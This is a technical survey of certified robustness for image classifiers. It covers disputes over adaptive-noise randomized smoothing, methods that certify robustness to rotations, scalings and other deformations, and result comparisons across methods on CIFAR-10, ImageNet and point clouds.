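According to Súkeník and colleagues, the radius formula loses its meaning once the guarantee depends on the memory. They propose a deliberately naive method that classifies with a very small constant σ and gives every image the same radius. They say that radii of 4 or 5 would cause no clashes on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, so every image would pass the memory check. Certified accuracy at radius 4 would then equal ordinary accuracy, which is 79.9% for one of the fixed-noise baselines of Alfarra and colleagues, whose own method certifies at most 0.7% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 2.5.

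Alfarra and colleagues reply that no two differently labelled images had overlapping balls in any of their experiments. They suggest three reasons: images lie very far apart compared with the certified radii, images that are close together tend to get the same label, and σ stays at or below about 1, which limits the radii to about 4. They also argue that arbitrary radii would score badly. With large balls, later images would either fall inside them and get the wrong label or have their own balls shrunk, while small balls would certify little.

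The argument about large balls holds only if images arrive densely enough for the balls to meet. On CIFAR-10 the balls do not meet, and the explanation that images lie far apart applies to a naive radius of 4 as well. Because the memory had no effect, the published accuracies are exactly what the formula gives without it, so the absence of clashes is no evidence that the radii are right. A somewhat larger test set would probably not change this, because in data with many dimensions the distance to the nearest neighbour falls much more slowly than Súkeník and colleagues expect. They expect it to fall with the square root of the number of images, which is the rate for points spread over a plane.

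Still, the critics go too far when they call the radius a random formula. Inside a ball that the formula produced, the label in memory is also the label that smoothing with σ*(x) would give. The memory in effect holds σ constant throughout the ball, as the standard proof assumes. A naive radius of 4 lacks this justification, because no smoothed classifier need give that label across the ball.

Certified accuracy on a test set does not measure this difference. A better test would attack each image within its certified ball and count how often the prediction differs from the certified one when the system computes σ afresh for each attacked image and keeps no memory of earlier inputs. Without such a test, the gains from per-image noise are not comparable with certificates at a fixed σ, which also hold for images the system has not processed before.

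### How much the noise may vary

Without a memory, a proof has to allow for a different noise level at the perturbed image. Súkeník and colleagues show that in high dimensions the two levels can differ only very slightly. Let σ₀ be the noise level at the certified image and σ₁ the level at the perturbed image. If σ₁/σ₀ is below the value in the table, no certificate based on pA can cover the perturbed image, however close it is. MNIST is a set of small images of handwritten digits.

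| Data (values per image) | pA = 0.9 | pA = 0.99 | pA = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (784) | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 (3,072) | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet (196,608) | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

This happens because Gaussian noise in many dimensions has an almost constant length. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, with a standard deviation of only 0.35. At σ = 0.475, the typical length is 26.3. A ball of radius 26.9 around the image contains 1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.5 and about 95% at σ = 0.475. A base classifier that returns B inside this ball and A outside it has pA = 0.99 at σ = 0.5, but lowering σ by 5% changes the smoothed label to B, even though the image is unchanged.

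A similar limit applies when σ₁ is higher than σ₀. If the second point is some distance from the first, σ₀ and σ₁ must be even closer, because the perturbation uses up part of the margin. *SmoothMix* (2021), a paper on training smoothed classifiers, proves a related theorem and also concludes that the noise must be almost constant across the region to be certified.

These limits describe the worst case over all base classifiers with a given pA. The classifier in the example distinguishes two noise levels by the length of the noise vector, which image networks are not trained to do. The theorem therefore shows only that pA cannot prove the certificates of Alfarra and colleagues without further information about σ. The certificates may still be true for their networks. Súkeník and colleagues doubt that such a noisy search would keep σ within a few percent throughout a ball. Their doubt is reasonable,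 since two searches on the same image can end at different values, but they did not measure the variation.

### A noise level that changes slowly

The alternative from Súkeník and colleagues replaces the search with an explicit function:

σ(x) = σ_b exp(r(d(x) − m)).

Here d(x) is the mean distance from x to its k nearest training images, σ_b is a base noise level, m is a constant that centres the distances, and r controls how fast σ changes. The idea is that an image far from all others is probably also far from a decision boundary and can take more noise. The CIFAR-10 experiments use k = 20, m = 5 and r = 0.01, so σ changes by at most about 1% per unit of distance. The function depends only on the training set, so every device computes the same σ and needs no memory.

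To certify a radius R, the method uses the lowest and highest noise levels possible at that distance, σ(x)exp(−rR) and σ(x)exp(rR). For each, it computes the probability of the wrong label under the worst-case base classifier. The certified radius is the largest R at which both probabilities stay below one half. For the same σ(x) and pA, this radius cannot exceed the standard one, so any gain must come from choosing a better σ(x).

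On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the method modestly outperforms constant noise at base levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly because some images get a larger σ, which raises the maximum radius that can be certified. It is generally worse at 0.5. Neither ordinary accuracy nor the imbalance between classes changes significantly. Súkeník and colleagues suggest that Euclidean distance between images is a poor guide to their distance from a decision boundary.

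In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) tested the published code on 200 CIFAR-10 images. Its ordinary accuracy was lower than with constant noise (59.1% against 63.6% at σ = 0.5).

The method does not run on ImageNet. It computes worst-case probabilities from the noncentral chi-squared distribution, which describes the squared length of Gaussian noise around a shifted centre. The two noise levels must be nearly equal on ImageNet, which makes the distribution's inputs so large that the computation is numerically unstable.

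### Later methods with a sound proof

Lyu and colleagues let the system adapt to the image, but only after adding noise to it. Their method looks at each image twice. From a first noisy copy, a network computes a mask that gives every pixel value a weight between 0 and 1. The method multiplies the original image by the mask, adds fresh noise and classifies a weighted combination of the two noisy versions. An attacker can influence the mask only through the first noisy copy, and differential privacy limits that influence. The theory also gives the combined effect of several looks at noise levels σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The radius is the standard one with

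1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

This radius is the same as for a single look at the combined noise level, so the formula has no penalty for adapting between looks. For example, two looks at σ = 0.71 are equivalent to one at σ = 0.5.

The benefit comes from lowering the noise in the second look when the mask removes much of the image. If the mask keeps one ninth of the pixels, the noise level drops to a third. This works against an attacker who may change every pixel value by a small fixed amount, because the mask removes the changes outside the kept area. An attacker limited by the total Euclidean size of the change could put all of it on the kept pixels, so the method brings no gain for the kind of certificate Alfarra and colleagues study.

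The gains are large when the relevant part of the image is small. One task was to tell whether the mouth in a face photograph is slightly open. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy on this task rose from 45.0% to 79.3% for changes of up to 0.004 per pixel value (about one brightness step in 255). On ImageNet, it rose only from 48.9% to 50.5% for changes of up to 0.001. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 26 seconds instead of 12.

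*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends the approach to the many steps of a diffusion model. It uses privacy filters, which let the privacy guarantee of each step depend on earlier results as long as the total stays below a preset limit.

Another approach combines several smoothed classifiers, each with its own fixed σ. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) arranges them in a cascade, in which a classifier that abstains passes the image on to the next. A perturbation could change which classifier makes the prediction, so a certificate has to cover the earlier abstentions as well as the final label. The method needs no memory, but Sun and colleagues object that it always uses the largest σ that can certify the image, even though a smaller σ often gives a larger radius.

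In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun and colleagues prove that the standard radius remains valid if σ is constant within the certified ball, even if it varies outside. This result avoids the dimension limit because σ is constant within the ball. When σ₁ equals σ₀, the worst case of Súkeník and colleagues is again a flat boundary, which gives the standard radius. Sun and colleagues instead credit their proof technique, which is based on Lipschitz continuity.

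The separate smoothed classifier that picks σ also certifies that σ stays constant. Either this certificate or the one for the label may fail, so the method splits the permitted error probability equally between them. With 100,000 noisy copies of the input and a total error probability of 0.001, the split lowers the maximum certifiable radius only from 3.81σ to 3.79σ.

The larger drawback is that images near the border between two choices of σ get a small certified radius, however robust their label is. Suppose the separate classifier in the disc example picks σ = 0.25 within 10 of the origin and σ = 20 beyond that. The origin then has label 1 regardless of the order in which the points arrive, and the certified radius at (50, 0) cannot exceed 40, its distance to the border.

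## Certifying rotations, scalings and other image deformations

Rotating a picture by a few degrees leaves it recognisable but changes many of its pixel values. For example, if a 32 by 32 picture is black on the left and white on the right, rotating it by 10° about its centre moves the boundary across two thin wedges and switches about 45 pixels between black and white. With three colours per pixel and values from 0 to 1, this change has a Euclidean length of about 11. An ordinary certificate at σ = 0.5 can cover changes of length 1.91 at most.

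Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with rotations of up to 30°, and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 21.4%. Testing individual angles cannot prove that a network is robust to such an attack, because the label could still change between two tested angles. But the attacker chooses only one number, the angle, so a certificate can cover a range of angles instead of a ball of pixel values. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, put extra layers in front of the network that take the angle or colour shift as input and compute the altered picture. With these layers, verifiers certified ranges two to three orders of magnitude larger than the same verifiers did when they treated the alteration as a general change in pixel values.

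### Adding noise to positions

DeformRS, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2022, moves the noise of randomized smoothing from pixel values to pixel positions. A deformation gives each pixel position p a displacement v, and the new picture takes at p the colour that the original has at p + v. That point usually lies between pixels, so bilinear interpolation fills in a weighted average of the four nearest ones. Write I(x, p + v) for the resampled picture. Alfarra and colleagues define two smoothed classifiers:

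- DeformRS-VF, for vector fields, gives every pixel its own random displacement: E[ f(I(x, p + ε)) ].
- DeformRS-Par adds the noise to the parameters φ of one kind of deformation, such as the angle of a rotation: E[ f(I(x, p + v_{φ+ε})) ].

Let ξ be the change in the displacements or in the parameters. The label stays the same as long as

‖ξ‖₁ ≤ λ(pA − pB), for uniform noise between −λ and λ,

‖ξ‖₂ ≤ (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), for Gaussian noise.

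Here ‖ξ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes and ‖ξ‖₂ is the Euclidean length. The Gaussian formula is the usual randomized smoothing radius, and the same Lipschitz argument proves it when applied to positions or parameters instead of pixel values.

For a single angle, the uniform formula follows from how the classifier averages over angles from −λ to λ. Rotating the image by t shifts this range by t, which replaces a fraction t/(2λ) of the angles with new ones. At worst, the leading label's probability falls by t/(2λ) and the runner-up's rises by the same amount, so the gap pA − pB closes when t = λ(pA − pB). With λ = 18°, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the certificate covers rotations of up to 18 × 0.8 = 14.4° in either direction.

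The certified angle therefore cannot exceed λ. One row of the appendix exceeds this limit: for ImageNet with λ = 90°, it lists 24.2% certified accuracy at 120° and 17% at 180°. The row is probably mislabelled. The headline ImageNet result of 39% at 10° does not depend on it, since the row for λ = 108° has the same figure.

### From one angle to every possible deformation

Rotation (one parameter), scaling (one) and translation (two) are special cases of affine deformations, which have six parameters. With pixel coordinates (n, m) scaled to run from −1 to 1, an affine deformation displaces each pixel by (an + bm + e, cn + dm + f). If a network is trained and smoothed on random affine deformations, one certificate covers every affine deformation, including combinations of rotation, scaling and translation, for which √(a² + b² + c² + d² + e² + f²) is within the Gaussian radius.

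One combination, a shear by s followed by a rotation by θ, comes from Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*. Its parameters are a = cos θ − 1, b = s cos θ − sin θ, c = sin θ, d = s sin θ + cos θ − 1 and e = f = 0, which together have length

√(s² − 2s sin θ − 4 cos θ + 4).

For rotations within 2° and shears from 0 to 2%, the length is greatest, at 0.0651, when θ = −2° and s = 0.02, which give b ≈ 0.055 and c ≈ −0.035. Alfarra and colleagues certify 91.28% of CIFAR-10 images and 43.6% of ImageNet images at that radius. Combining rotations within 10°, scaling within 20% and shifts of up to about five pixels gives a length of 0.503, and at that radius they certify 50.41% of CIFAR-10 images.

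This method is conservative because a ball of radius 0.0651 in six dimensions contains many other deformations, including shifts of a whole CIFAR-10 pixel. An image fails the test if any of them might change its label.

DeformRS-Par can also handle smooth ripples and stretches, which it describes by the lowest frequencies of a cosine expansion of the displacements. The experiments use eight coefficients and certify 80% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.2. This radius is hard to interpret visually, so the paper shows samples from the certified region.

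DeformRS-VF covers every kind of deformation, but only when the deformation is tiny. Moving a 32 by 32 picture by 2 pixels displaces all 1,024 positions by 2, so the displacement has length 2√(32·32) = 64. (The paper prints √(2MN) for an image of M by N pixels, about 45 here, which is too small.) 60% of CIFAR-10 images reach a certified radius of about 2, which allows the whole picture to shift by a sixteenth of a pixel. If only a 4 by 4 patch moved, it could shift by half a pixel.

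### Images that arrive already rotated

The theorem behind DeformRS-Par compares averages over deformations of the original image x. If the angle changes by ξ, the classifier averages over images resampled once from x, at angles ξ + ε. But when an attacker submits a rotated image, that image has already been resampled, and smoothing resamples it again.

Interpolating an image twice does not give the same result as interpolating it once. A picture shifted half a pixel to the right and then half a pixel back with bilinear interpolation ends up blurred, as *GAN-based iterative motion estimation in HASTE MRI* (2024) explains. A row of pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 becomes 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 after the first shift and 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0 after the second. Li and colleagues note that, for the same reason, two rotations of 15° give a slightly different picture from one of 30°.

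For some deformations, the parameters would not add even with perfect interpolation. Suppose the attacker enlarges a picture by a factor of 1.2 and the classifier then scales it by 1 + ε. The combined factor is 1.2 + 1.2ε, whereas the theorem describes 1.2 + ε, so the noise is wider as well as shifted. Angles about a fixed axis add, but general affine parameters do not. *TPC* (2022), on smoothing for three-dimensional data, distinguishes transformations whose parameters add from those that only compose into another of the same kind, because only the first group has a straightforward certificate. Muravev and Petiushko's *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) develops a separate method for parameters that multiply and applies it to gamma correction, a common brightness adjustment.

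Alfarra and colleagues partly acknowledge the gap. Their threat model lets the attacker change only the parameters of the deformation, which they describe in their appendix as more relaxed than certifying the predictions on deformed inputs. They consider it useful for simulators and generative models, where an attacker may control an object's pose, for example, but not the finished image. They also motivate the work with accidental camera movements, but these fit the theorem less well because a tilted camera takes a new picture of the scene, and the theorem covers only pictures computed from the original one.

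No published paper appears to make this objection to DeformRS by name, but Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) had already made it about an almost identical construction, BaseSPT, in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*. They class BaseSPT as a heuristic defence for rotations, with no certificate. It works well in practice, and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 26% to 85% against the worst of 100 random rotations within 30°. The networks in DeformRS are therefore probably also robust to rotated images submitted to them, although the theorem does not prove it.

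### Two ways to close the gap

Fischer and colleagues handle interpolation error by making the classifier insensitive to it. They compute a bound E on the Euclidean distance between a picture rotated twice and the same picture rotated once by the total angle. They then smooth twice. An inner classifier adds ordinary pixel noise and certifies a radius of at least E around each rotated copy, so it gives the same label after one interpolation or two. An outer classifier averages the inner one over random angles, and the angle certificate applies to the result.

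The bound depends on the original image, which a deployed system does not have. With pixel noise this would not matter, because a ball around the received image also contains the original, but rotating a received image back does not recover the original. Fischer and colleagues offer a bound estimated from training images, which on CIFAR-10 is 0.55 and holds for about 99% of images. They also offer a bound for each individual image, computed from intervals that contain every value each pixel could have had in the original. Both require a lot of computation. In the most demanding CIFAR-10 setting, each image needs 200 rotations with 15,000 noisy copies each, or three million passes through the network. On ImageNet they checked only ten random angles when estimating the error, so those certificates hold only against random attacks.

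Li and colleagues avoid the second rotation. Their classifier for rotated images adds ordinary pixel noise and never rotates its input. To certify a range of angles, they:

1. rotate the original to many evenly spaced angles (556 in their CIFAR-10 timing);
2. compute the ordinary certified radius of each rotated copy and take the smallest, R;
3. bound the distance from the picture at any angle in between to the nearest copy, using 200 further angles in each gap and a limit on how fast the pixel values can change with the angle;
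4. certify the whole range if this distance is below R.

For translation, the smoothing is over the shift itself, and two successive shifts must equal a single shift by their sum. Rounding every shift to whole pixels removes the interpolation, and a reflection of the picture fills the empty border. A black border would break the proof, because content pushed out of the frame by one shift could not be brought back by the next. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to more complex transformations, whose parameters do not combine so simply.

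### Comparing the results

The table gives certified accuracy against rotations as a percentage of all test images. The figures for Li and colleagues come from the final version of their paper, as do those for Balunović and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 10° | CIFAR-10, 30° | ImageNet, 30° | Covers submitted rotated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfarra and colleagues | 91.8 | 88.8 | 34.8 | no |
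| Li and colleagues | 70.6 | 63.6 | 30.4 | yes |
| Balunović and colleagues | 62.5 | 10.6 | – | yes |
| Fischer and colleagues | 37 | 22 | 16 | yes, on ImageNet only for random attacks |
| Mohapatra and colleagues | 21.8 | – | – | yes |

DeformRS has the highest figures but the weakest guarantee. Alfarra and colleagues say the comparisons with Balunović, Fischer and Li are not direct because the threat models differ, and they treat only the comparison with Mohapatra and colleagues as direct. But that comparison is not direct either, because Mohapatra and colleagues certify an ordinary network that classifies the rotated picture itself, so their guarantee also covers submitted images. The networks also differ, since Balunović and colleagues certified small four-layer networks, while DeformRS uses an 18-layer residual network trained on heavily rotated pictures.

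Some of the figures that the DeformRS paper gives for competing methods need correcting. It lists 87.8% for Balunović and colleagues at 10° on CIFAR-10 and claims a lead of four points. But the 87.8% is the share certified among the correctly classified images in a sample of 100, and the network's ordinary accuracy was 71.2%. Over all images, the figure is 62.5% and the lead is 29 points. Their 54.2% for rotation with shear likewise drops to about 37%, compared with 91.28% for DeformRS. The 63.8% cited for Li and colleagues on CIFAR-10 comes from an earlier version of their work. Fischer and colleagues have since corrected their own results for a programming error.

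On ImageNet, DeformRS reaches 39% certified accuracy for rotations within 10°, compared with 33% for Li and colleagues. At λ = 108°, the smoothed classifier labels only 40% of unrotated images correctly, so nearly all the lost accuracy comes from the training and noise rather than the certificate. DeformRS has a larger lead on scaling, with 90.3% against 58.4% on CIFAR-10 for changes within 20%.

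For ImageNet translations of up to five pixels, DeformRS certifies 48.2% of images, compared with 63.3% for Li and colleagues. The DeformRS appendix implies a slightly lower figure, since no setting there exceeds 47.6% even at four pixels. Alfarra and colleagues attribute the shortfall to poor training of the base classifier, whose smoothed version correctly classifies only about 52% of unshifted images. The gap widens as shifts get larger. On CIFAR-10, DeformRS certifies at most 26.6% at 19 pixels, while Li and colleagues certify 80.8% at 20. Li and colleagues have an easier task because they use reflected borders, which keep the content in the frame.

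The stronger guarantee takes more time. Alfarra and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the method of Li and colleagues took 37 times as long as DeformRS for rotations and 77 times as long for scaling. A certified network is also not always much more robust than an undefended one. Under the strongest rotation attacks of up to 30° on ImageNet, the certified network of Li and colleagues kept 37.8% accuracy and an undefended network kept 37.0%.

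### Point clouds

The interpolation problem does not arise when the input has no pixel grid. A point cloud is a set of points in space, such as a laser scanner produces, and rotating it only changes the points' coordinates. *3DeformRS* (Pérez, Pérez et al., 2022) adapts DeformRS-Par to classifiers of point clouds. Its authors include Alfarra and Ghanem but not Torr or Bibi.

Pérez and colleagues argue that without interpolation, certifying the deformation's parameters is equivalent to certifying the input. This holds when composing two deformations adds their parameters, as it does for rotation about one axis, translation and twisting. It does not follow for general affine changes, rotations about several axes or tapering, all of which they also test.

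Their main comparison is with 3DCertify, which bounds a network's outputs deterministically. For rotations within 3° about the vertical axis, the results in percent are:

| Points in the cloud | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DCertify | 93.5 | 66.7 | 37.1 |
| 3DeformRS | 97.8 | 100 | 100 |

The deterministic bounds loosen as the point cloud grows, while the smoothing certificate depends only on the classifier's votes on noisy samples. For 64-point clouds on a CPU, 3DCertify took about 13,000 seconds to certify rotations of 1° and 89,000 seconds for 10°. 3DeformRS took about 40 seconds per noise level, regardless of the angle.

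The 3DeformRS figures are somewhat optimistic, because they use the largest certified radius for each cloud across as many as 18 noise levels, and there may be no single smoothed classifier that achieves them all. Much of the robustness also comes from training. PointNet, the network in this comparison, was trained with rotations on synthetic shapes, where its average certified rotation was 2.64 radians (about 151°). On real scans, where it was trained without rotations, the average was 0.30 radians (17°).

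### Certifying camera motion

Recent work on safety-critical systems has returned to deterministic verification, which covers submitted images and has no failure probability. Balunović and colleagues laid the groundwork with DeepG. For each pixel, it samples some angles and fits one straight line just below the observed values and another just above. It then computes how far the true curve could cross each line between the samples and moves the line by that much. A standard verifier checks the network on all pixel values between the lines. In *Certified geometric robustness* (2026), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA tightened these bounds and moved the computation to graphics processors. Their tool handles rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, and they report better precision and speed than earlier verifiers.

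*Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026) applies smoothing over deformations to watermarking, treating watermark detection as binary classification and using certificates for affine transformations. The interpolation error matters here because someone trying to remove a watermark submits an image that is already altered.

Certified ranges remain small in safety-critical applications. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) verifies networks against homographies, the changes of perspective that a moving camera produces when it views a flat surface. One test case was a classifier used to inform pilots whether the runway is visible, trained without any robustness objective. The method could certify 16% of test images against camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% against rotations of 1°. In the paper's other experiments, filling the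 image borders with copied image content gave better robustness than leaving them black, because the network may not have seen stark borders in training.
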